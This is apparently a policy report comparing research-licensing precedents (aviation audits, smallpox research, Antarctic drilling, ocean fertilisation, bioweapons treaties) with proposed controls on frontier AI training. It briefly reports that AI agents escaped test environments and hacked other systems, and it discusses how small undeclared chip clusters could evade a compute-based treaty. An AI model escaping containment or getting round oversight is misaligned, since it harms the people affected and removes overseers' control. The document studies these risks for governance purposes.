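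Pakistan's problem was the licences themselves. The government grounded 262 pilots in June 2020 on suspicion of cheating in their licence tests, and Reuters' *Pakistan says ICAO withdaws safety objection after pilot scandal* (2022) reports that ICAO considered its concerns resolved in January 2022. European regulators barred the national airline from flying to Europe until late 2024. Both countries had strong reasons to fix their regulators, since an airline that cannot land abroad loses much of its business.

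ICAO attributes some of the long fall in fatal accidents to the audits, along with better technology and other measures. The audits may well have helped, but accidents were already falling in some regions before 1999, and aircraft improved everywhere. Scores from repeat audits are more direct evidence. They rose in 50 audits, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. That is a modest net gain, and the declines show that a regulator can deteriorate after passing.

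The programme is also slow. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports 20 audit activities and seven postponements in 2025. At that rate, one visit to each of the 193 member states would take almost ten years. Auditors recorded 2,862 findings in 2025 and closed 985. The programme's new head wants to explore whether results should expire after a set number of years. Six states, including Somalia and Yemen, had never had an audit by the end of 2024.

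### Certifying AI regulators

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes applying this model to AI. An International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions, meaning countries or other territories with their own regulator, rather than license companies or their projects. Each state would write its own rules to meet an agreed minimum, and the organisation would check both the rules and the state's ability to enforce them.

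In the version the proposal sketches, a state would need three kinds of licence to qualify:

- one for developing and deploying frontier models above a compute threshold, for which 10²⁴ FLOP is the example
- one for the companies that train such models
- one for data centres above about 1,000 specialised chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies or projects

States would enforce the system through trade by refusing imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export AI chips to those jurisdictions, and certification could require a state to put these restrictions into its own law. Punishing a treaty violator usually takes political effort because somebody has to decide to do it. These restrictions would apply automatically, so a government would have to make an effort to stop them.

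Some evidence supports relying on trade. A 2022 review of international treaties, cited by Trager and colleagues, found that most had failed to produce their intended effects but that those with trade and finance provisions did better. It is less clear whether AI trade resembles air travel, because a customs officer can see which airline a plane belongs to but cannot tell from a car or a piece of software which AI model helped to design it. If companies use AI in nearly everything they make, a ban on goods that "embody" uncertified AI would cover nearly all trade with the target country, and governments would hesitate to impose it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products and expect that export rules will have to evolve.

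Certifying regulators helps protect company secrets. An international inspector inside a leading AI company could learn its training methods and pass them on. Under this proposal, only the company's home regulator would go inside, and the international organisation would examine the regulator. The organisation could still follow the technology to some extent. If it knew how much compute went into each model and how the models scored on tests, it could estimate how fast training methods were improving without seeing them, and lower its thresholds accordingly.

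But other countries would then depend on the home regulator's honesty. A government that wanted its companies to get ahead could pass a well-written law but enforce it weakly. To address this, the proposal would have auditors assess results as well as legislation, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering. Weak enforcement is easier to detect in aviation, because an unsafe airline eventually has accidents that other countries can see. If an AI regulator ignored secret training runs, other countries might see no sign of it until it was too late.

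Powerful countries are another difficulty. Thailand needed access to American airports much more than the United States needed Thai airlines. The United States and China, which have the leading AI companies and large markets at home, face no comparable pressure. Trager and colleagues concede that the permanent members of the Security Council share interests in aviation and nuclear power, but that their interests in regulating AI diverge somewhat. They also warn that if a key state left the agreement, others might follow. Their suggestions include reserving board seats for the most advanced AI states and starting with a small group of willing countries.

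The proposal covers only civilian AI, and it does not license research on training methods. A discovery made on a few chips would affect the system only once the organisation adjusted its thresholds. MIRI's draft would ban all training above the proposal's example threshold, so a state could earn its certificate by licensing runs that the draft would prohibit.

### Live smallpox virus

A World Health Organization (WHO) committee that deals only with the smallpox virus has the closest control over experiments of any international body. After WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, countries destroyed their samples or handed them over, until two official collections remained, at CDC in Atlanta and at a research institute in Moscow. Russia moved its collection to the Vector institute in Siberia in 1994. The World Health Assembly, in which all of WHO's member states vote, planned to have both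 collections destroyed. In 1999 it postponed the destruction to allow some research and asked for a group of experts to oversee that research.

A scientist at either laboratory who wants to use live variola virus, which causes smallpox, submits a proposal to the Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research. The committee considers whether the work is essential for public health and whether it needs the live virus, then advises WHO, which approves or rejects the proposal. Approved projects have mostly concerned vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostic tests. The laboratories report their results to the committee, usually every year, and WHO teams regularly inspect both sites for safety.

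WHO therefore makes a decision that closely resembles licensing but is legally weaker. The Assembly's resolutions are recommendations, and neither the United States nor Russia has signed a treaty that gives WHO a veto over its laboratories. In November 2001, after the anthrax letters, the Bush administration announced that it would keep the American virus until better drugs and vaccines existed, although the Assembly had set a deadline of the end of 2002 for destruction. In May 2002 the Assembly dropped the deadline, and it has not agreed on a new one.

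Both countries have nevertheless submitted their research for review for more than 25 years. The arrangement gives them international approval to keep a virus that every other country has given up. It also covers only two laboratories, and no researcher elsewhere can legitimately obtain a natural sample. When the forgotten vials turned up near Washington in 2014, the United States invited WHO to witness their destruction.

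The committee has had more trouble with research outside those laboratories. WHO prohibits anyone from synthesising the complete smallpox genome and any other laboratory from holding more than 20 percent of it, but countries have to enforce these rules themselves. The Canadian group that built horsepox virus told the committee in 2016, after it had succeeded. The group had not needed WHO's approval because horsepox is a different virus, although the same method would probably work for smallpox.

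### Drilling in Antarctica

The 1991 environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty requires prior review across a whole continent where science is the main activity. A research team must assess the expected environmental impact of its plans, which determines how much review they need. Work with less than a "minor or transitory" impact can go ahead at once. If the impact is likely to be minor or transitory, the team prepares a short evaluation for its own government. Anything greater, such as a new research station or a deep drilling project, requires a comprehensive evaluation that other countries can examine.

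For the largest projects, the government publishes a draft evaluation and sends it to all the parties, which have 90 days to comment. It also sends the draft to an expert committee at least 120 days before the next annual meeting of the treaty states. The government may not make its final decision until the treaty states have had a chance to discuss the draft at that meeting, but it never has to wait more than 15 months. It must then answer the comments in a final evaluation and circulate it at least 60 days before work starts.

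The government that proposed a project makes the final decision. The meeting can criticise the plan but cannot forbid it. The procedure is binding, so the government must consider objections before it decides. A party that believes another has ignored the procedure can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice.

Russia's drilling at Lake Vostok tested this. The lake is under nearly four kilometres of ice, and scientists thought it might contain microbes isolated for millions of years. In 1998 the Russian team stopped drilling more than 100 metres above the water because of fears that the kerosene-based fluid in the borehole would contaminate it. Russia later circulated a draft evaluation of its plan to sample the lake, and other countries questioned whether the method was safe. Russia supplied more information and went ahead, reaching the water in February 2012.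 Some of the first samples contained drilling fluid.

The review is hard to call a success or a failure. It gave critics a formal opportunity to object and made Russia explain how it would keep the fluid out of the lake. The treaty states had never agreed to give one another a veto. A requirement to explain may be enough when the risk is a contaminated lake, but a country that seriously feared another's AI experiment would want the power to stop it.

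The 15-month limit is an interesting compromise, since it prevents other states from killing a project by delaying the discussion.

### Iron in the ocean

In much of the Southern Ocean, plankton grow slowly because the water contains little iron. Adding iron makes them bloom and absorb carbon dioxide, and some of that carbon may sink when they die. In 2007 companies were planning to do this and sell carbon credits, which alarmed the states that regulate dumping at sea. Their main agreement, the London Protocol of 1996, bans dumping anything except listed materials, which need a permit from a national authority.

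In 2008 the parties to the London Convention and the London Protocol resolved that countries should allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate scientific research. Two years later they adopted a framework for judging proposals. The national authority first checks whether the project is really research. It should have a testable question and peer review, and nobody should make money directly from the experiment. The authority then assesses the risk to the sea. Neither the 2008 resolution nor the framework is legally binding.

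A German and Indian expedition set out in January 2009, before the framework was ready. Germany's environment ministry wanted the experiment halted, while its research ministry supported it. The research ministry commissioned independent assessments, which found little risk, and let the ship proceed. Germany alone made this decision, even though the experiment took place on the high seas. The scientists fertilised about 300 square kilometres of ocean and found that small animals ate much of the bloom, so little extra carbon sank.

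In 2012 an American businessman working with a Haida village in western Canada had about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate poured into the Pacific without a permit, partly to feed salmon. Canadian officials investigated after the iron was in the water.

The parties adopted a binding amendment in October 2013. It would prohibit listed marine geoengineering activities unless the list allows states to permit them. Ocean fertilisation is the only activity listed so far, and a state could permit it only as legitimate research, after an assessment. The state would have to identify and notify countries that the experiment might affect, and it should consider advice from independent international experts. The national authority would make the final decision, and the meeting of the parties could not overturn a permit.

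The amendment has not entered into force because two-thirds of the protocol's more than 50 parties must accept it, and only a handful had done so by 2025. Even then it would bind only the states that accept it. The United States has never ratified the protocol itself. The parties have discussed adding newer techniques to the list, such as making seawater more alkaline so that it absorbs more carbon.

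This is the only one of these agreements that would require a research project to pass a binding, internationally set test of whether it is legitimate science before it could get a permit. Governments agreed on the text within about six years of the first commercial plans to fertilise the ocean, but more than a decade later most have not ratified it. They would give up very little by doing so, since few companies want to fertilise the ocean and no government thinks its security depends on it.

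### The treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons as completely as the later Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical ones. It requires each state to take "any necessary measures" at home, and national pathogen licences help to meet that duty. But the convention sets no quantity limits and requires no declarations of research. It has no inspectors, and its support office in Geneva employs only a few people. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where five countries have a veto. Since 1987 the parties have exchanged yearly reports on subjects such as high-containment laboratories, but these are not legally required and many states do not send them.

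Negotiators spent more than six years on a verification protocol with declarations and visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would expose the secrets of drug companies and its own biodefence programme. Supporters replied that even imperfect inspections would make cheating riskier. Both arguments have some merit, because developing an anthrax vaccine takes much the same equipment and skills as developing a weapon. The talks collapsed, and the parties did not give another group a mandate to discuss verification until 2022.

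The Soviet Union showed that a determined state could evade such a treaty. It was one of the three countries that kept the official text, yet it expanded its weapons programme after the convention took effect. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many at institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some respected Western scientists found the explanation plausible. The British and American governments did not get a detailed account of the programme until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected.

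## National controls on AI development in 2026

A treaty could rely on national permits only if countries issued them. As of late 2026, no government with a leading AI industry requires a licence for AI research as such, or approval before a company trains a model. Most government controls on AI apply instead to products on the market, to chips, or to technology that leaves the country.

### Models on the market

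The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model passes that level or the developer learns that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

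Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026), the Commission can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the Commission's consent to train or release a model, so in the terms used for other fields, this is a notification system with heavy penalties.

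The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but lawyers disagree about how far that exclusion goes. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026), the Commission asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and some lawyers think the exclusion exempts such testing from the Act. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, according to Reuters, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations as early as December.

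Both sides can find support in the text. An agent being tested inside a company is fairly clearly part of research and development. But the Act also requires developers to reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's development, and that duty would mean little if the Act did not apply before release. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these agents to leave the laboratory. The exclusion is least likely to protect a company that was testing a model already on sale. No court has ruled on these questions. Even if the Commission wins on all of them, companies will have to manage risks during development but will not need permission to begin.

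Under rules that took effect in August 2023, China requires a company to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator before it offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. This is officially a "filing", but regulators test the service and can refuse the filing, so it works much like a licence. The assessment mostly concerns the content the service produces, including politically forbidden content. The rules exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a company could train the country's most powerful model and use it internally for research without this permission.

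The United States has no comparable federal law, but several states have written their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and send state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027.

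California is unusual in asking about internal use, which matters because companies do research with models they have not released. However, the state only collects information, so a developer that has sent in its summary can continue the research.

### Chips and exports

The strictest American licences in this field apply to hardware. For several years Chinese companies could rent advanced American chips in other countries' data centres without importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. The Commerce Department's export control bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits (BIS, 2026).

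According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The rule counts data centres that work as one together, so operators cannot avoid it by splitting a cluster between sites. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

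This threshold would be much too high for a limit on dangerous research, since 760 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement, in roughly two weeks. The American rule has a different aim, and the duty depends on the customer's nationality. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May guidance that applied the same principle to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. An American company can buy as many chips as it can afford and use them for almost any research.

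A chip licence can carry conditions about use. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires anyone applying to export certain advanced chips to have an independent laboratory test every shipment and to list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. A government could add a condition about research. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests letting companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight of their training runs.

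The United States has loosened its controls on exporting AI models. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reported. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the category for model weights. Other parts of export law, including the deemed export rule, can still restrict what engineers share with foreign colleagues.

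China, by contrast, is moving towards tighter controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) describes a draft of 16 October that would control the export of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or an app. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) reports that exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

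An export licence requirement does not prevent a company from developing a technology at home, and both governments want their own companies to develop AI there. The controls would also stop applying to a new training method as soon as its inventors posted it online, because published work is exempt.

### Research without a licence

China comes closest to prior review of AI research. Trial rules on science ethics, in force since December 2023, require universities, institutes and companies to submit ethically sensitive projects to an ethics committee, which can reject them. Two kinds of AI project need a second review by outside experts: systems that can mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems for settings where they could endanger safety or health. Neither category depends on how much a project would advance AI in general, and institutions normally appoint their own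 committees.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to tell the US government about their largest training runs, those above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

| Control | What triggers it | Form | Effect on research inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP, for the strictest duties | Notification, with duties to manage risk | Disputed before release |
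| Chinese rules on generative AI | A public service that could influence opinion | In practice a licence | None before public release |
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP | Publication and notification | Reports on risks from internal use |
| US remote-access rule | Chips for data centres that serve certain foreign companies | Licence | Limits computing power for some foreign companies |
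| Chinese draft export controls | Transfer of a listed technology abroad | Licence | None, unless the work crosses a border |
| Chinese science ethics rules | An ethically sensitive project | Prior review | The committee can reject the project |

### The bills in Congress

The main frontier AI bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced with members of both parties on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements: documentation of each model, a risk management plan, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk. These duties would increase with the size of the developer. The list does not include approval before training.

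However, the bill would set licensing requirements for the evaluators, according to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). It would also override state laws on frontier AI, for three years in the draft that Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described in June. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the independent audits. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before new members take their seats in January.

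Other members have proposed simpler measures. One bill would require frontier AI developers to report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Another, unveiled after an OpenAI model hacked outside systems, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). Unlike under a licensing system, the government could act under the second bill only after it noticed a danger.

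In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

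The procedure would work as follows:

1. Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a company and its models. The company may pay them, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.
2. If they find an imminent risk of one of the listed kinds, they must tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).
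3. To block the model, the department must make its own detailed case to a federal court.
4. The court decides without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and must consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public.

Hashim reports several objections from AI safety advocates. The evaluators would certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, expects them to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, points out that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving a dangerous model available. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or safety, and because the draft would also override state laws, only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research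 better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as sensible policies the company had openly advocated since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

There is a reasonable case for prompt judicial review, which would help the law survive a free-speech challenge and give a company some protection against a hostile administration. But a requirement of imminent harm fits research badly, because the harm from a new training method is usually several steps away. The government could know that a project was dangerous and still be unable to meet the test.

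### Amodei's plan for blocking and waiting

About six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive asked for much stronger powers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but calls for slowing down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. He proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the general pace of progress.

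The first two elements would apply during development. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes the proposal that government should be able to block "internal frontier training/deployments" as well as releases if the risk to the public is unacceptable. The plan does not require the harm to be imminent. A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary decisions.

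Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself and has delayed the main training of its next model from November to January.

Suppose a company finishes a much stronger model every 120 days and wants to use each one to build the next. If it had to wait 14 days before using a new model this way, it would have 106 days of use before the next one was ready. A 90-day wait would leave only 30. The company could still use its older models during the wait, so the rule would slow the cycle without stopping research. The rule would also be fairly easy to enforce, because an inspector could compare the date when training ended with the computer logs, much as an embryo inspector checks dated records against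 the 14-day limit. The difficult part is deciding whether a new model is "significantly" more capable than the last.

SB 27, a California bill introduced on 8 December 2026, would impose a waiting period, starting from the last change to a frontier model's weights, before a company could use the model to automate frontier research. During that period, the company could still train the model further, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security. The bill would also cap the share of a company's computing power that goes to frontier research and development, including experiments. Both limits would apply from April 2027 to companies that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors, say they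 think it could meaningfully slow AI development.

SB 27 would restrict AI research directly, whoever pays for it, but would not require licenses for it. Companies would choose their own projects within the limits, and no official would judge whether a particular experiment was dangerous.

Amodei's power to block training could develop into something closer to a licence. Parekh calls the combination of testing and pacing "close to a license to train", but it would become a licence in the strict sense only if companies had to wait for a decision before they started training.

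Amodei now prefers to set the general pace of AI development with thresholds based on what a model can do, rather than limits on computing power. A company with better safeguards could go further, which gives it a reason to improve them. But developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, which Belfield gives as the reason governments use compute as a substitute. A regulator could test a model at intervals during training and stop the run if it crosses a threshold, but by then a copy with some of the dangerous abilities would already exist.

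| Proposal | Who evaluates | Power over training or internal use | State laws on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluators who meet licensing requirements | Audits, risk assessments and incident reports | Overridden |
| Anthropic's October draft | Evaluators who register and certify themselves | A court can block use if catastrophic harm is imminent | Overridden |
| Amodei's November plan | Government agencies or organisations they license | Government can block training and internal use, and companies must wait before using new models to build others | Mostly left in place |

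### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have already given outside evaluators access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. The company compares them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

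OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a great deal if OpenAI is about to use the model in question to build another.

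These evaluators can see research in progress, a large advantage over a regulator that reads a safety report after release. But the companies granted the access and largely set its terms. Bank examiners have legal powers, and American nuclear power plants must by law admit the government's resident inspectors. METR, by contrast, has no legal right to remain at Anthropic and no authority to stop an experiment. Amodei wants legislation to require such access at every frontier company, because a single company that refuses could endanger the public.

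So far the federal government has encouraged access without requiring it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that on 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding.

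### Regulatory capture and the speed of AI

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", the accusation that a leading company wants rules that protect it from competitors. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also reports a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic.

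The October draft gives critics some reason for suspicion, since it would have made Anthropic's models harder to block. The November plan is harder to explain as self-protection, because it would let the government stop Anthropic's training runs and leave states free to pass stricter laws. But strict rules can also favour incumbents. A well-funded company can more easily pay for permanent evaluators and get through a three-month wait than a newcomer can. High thresholds reduce this problem by exempting small developers, though they do less to help a start-up trying to become a frontier company. Congress could also take advice on the rules from people who do not work for the companies.

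*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) raises a more basic objection, that AI changes too fast for traditional licensing. It proposes instead to track chips, protect model weights from theft, and give companies incentives to prevent misuse. It also predicts that the threat of sabotage will deter great powers from seeking dominance through AI. None of these measures requires officials to understand each new training method. Sabotage, however, would work only if intelligence agencies found the right project in time, and it could start a wider conflict.

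The objection is convincing about detailed rules, which an American agency can take most of a year to revise. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei himself compared legislators to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who takes a day to say hello.

Individual decisions can be much faster. Belfield proposes that companies first notify the government of planned frontier training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually wait for approval, as companies already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biology. In 2024 Belfield expected only a few companies to each do one or two such runs a year, after long planning and at enormous cost. A regulator could review that many runs while the companies prepared. Leading companies now release models far more often, but not every release requires a new run of that size.

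Belfield's argument assumes that progress will keep depending on very large training runs. The case would be much weaker, Belfield says, if better algorithms or training across many sites changed that. A regulator would then face too many small experiments to approve one by one, especially if AI agents ran them.

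## Where an international regime for AI research has no close precedent

The precedents are weakest for small experiments. Much of MIRI's draft agreement builds on established practice, since states already declare chemical plants, count warheads and admit foreign inspectors. But six features of an international regime for AI research would have no close precedent.

### Research that needs no scarce material

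The draft lets anyone keep AI chips with the computing capacity of 16 H100s without declaring them. Scher and colleagues worked out what such a cluster could train. With 8-bit arithmetic, and the chips running at half their top speed, it performs

16 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

Training above 10²² FLOP needs approval, and a run of that size would take about 7.3 days. A run at the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would take two years, which they consider somewhat impractical.

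Suppose somebody finds a method that gets the same result with a tenth of the operations. The two-year run shrinks to about 73 days. It would still be illegal without approval, because it uses 10²³ FLOP, but the cluster is lawful and its owner does not have to report it. If the group keeps training for the full two years, it gets a model that would have taken 10²⁵ FLOP with the old method, ten times the ceiling. A second tenfold gain would cut the original run to 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval.

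At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues use, a tenfold gain takes about two years. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates a slower rate for small models, about 1.6-fold a year, at which a tenfold gain would take almost five years. That estimate comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s, half the hardware that the draft leaves undeclared. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes in January 2025, and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year, about a 19-fold gain overall. The estimated yearly rate is much lower because the analysis spreads the contest's gains over the seven years since 2019, when OpenAI released the model that the contest started from.

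These gains may not carry over to large models. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks probably won't, and the biggest past improvements helped mainly at large scale. A tenfold gain in the contest might therefore shorten the two-year run by much less than a factor of ten.

There is better evidence that small clusters can produce ideas that matter at full scale. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which Scher cites, covers 36 methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed on eight H100s or fewer. The published experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which the 16-chip cluster could perform in 42 minutes. The study leaves out failed experiments and the leading companies' secret methods. In its data, the computing power used for a typical innovation is also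 growing fast, and if the trend continued to 2028, the median would be around 1,000 H100s. A limit on undeclared chips would then hold back more research, although scientists working under it would learn to use less computing power.

Would any existing national model have caught the research behind the tenfold gain?

| National model | Would it have caught the research? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for a material, as for plutonium or anthrax | Only if the group went over the 16-chip limit | Possibly never |
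| List of restricted experiments | Only if officials had already listed the method | Before the work |
| Licence for each project, as for human embryos | Yes, if the group applied | Before the work |
| Condition on public funding | Only if the group took public money and somebody foresaw the gain | Before or during the grant |
| Secrecy and export law | Only if somebody sought a patent or shared the method with foreigners | After the discovery |
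| Strictest EU and Californian rules on AI | No, because they start at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP | Never |

The July 2026 policy on pathogens, the broadest of the American funding conditions, mostly exempts work done only on a computer, which would include all of this AI research. The British embryo model is the best precedent, but it depends on scientists applying. An embryologist who doesn't apply still has to get embryos from a clinic that keeps records, while an AI researcher needs only a server that the draft allows anyone to own.

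The draft's list of approved training methods would help inspectors only if the group trained on a declared cluster, and the 73-day run does not require one. Scher calls clusters of fewer than eight H100s "effectively undetectable" and knows of no technique that could reliably find them all. Scher and colleagues suggest that the limit might have to fall from 16 chips to eight, which would lengthen the run from 73 days to 146.

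The nearest international precedent is the IAEA's Additional Protocol, under which states declare their nuclear research. But an engineer who secretly designs a better centrifuge still needs uranium and a plant to enrich it, and inspectors can look for both. In AI, the chips used to test an idea may also be enough to put it to use.

### A ban on general improvement

Most research controls specify a pathogen, a quantity or a day of development, and even the July 2026 policy lists seven outcomes. MIRI's draft instead restricts general improvement in AI methods and chips. Scher and colleagues would also allow other approaches to be added if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, and give connectomics, the mapping of connections in the brain, as one example.

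As precedents for the compute ceiling they cite treaties with numerical limits. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which hindered work on larger warheads at least somewhat. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and made the naval powers scrap dozens of them, so states have accepted a ceiling below what they already had. (In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 AI models exceeded the draft's ceiling.)

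Both treaties are decent precedents for a ceiling but poor ones for a research ban, because they left engineers free to improve anything the numerical limits did not cover. After 1922 the navies competed in cruisers, which the treaty restricted much less. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research precisely to prevent that kind of shift, so this part of their plan goes beyond the precedents.

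A 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons comes closer, since it banned a weapon before armies had adopted it. But it prohibits only using and transferring one kind of laser. Scher and colleagues point out that its wording is not designed to prevent anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident.

The draft's exemption for particular applications would be hard to apply. Byte-pair encoding, which language models still use to split words into pieces, began as a method for machine translation, as did the transformer. Another of Barnett's 36 methods, FlashAttention, performs the same calculation as earlier software but spends less time moving data, and an official could easily have taken it for routine engineering.

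In a commentary for CEPA, a Washington think tank, James Lewis argues that nobody yet understands AI well enough to write durable thresholds for it. Missile exporters, by contrast, can use a rocket's range and payload. Lewis thinks blanket bans appeal to people because they don't require the hard work of identifying the specific risk. Scher and colleagues favor breadth because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to look for a different route to superintelligence. They are probably right, but a broader rule also makes it harder for a court to decide whether a researcher has broken it.

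### Rules that two governments can change for everyone

The Director-General's thirty-day changes to the boundary of restricted research would bind every member state, but only the United States and China could veto them.

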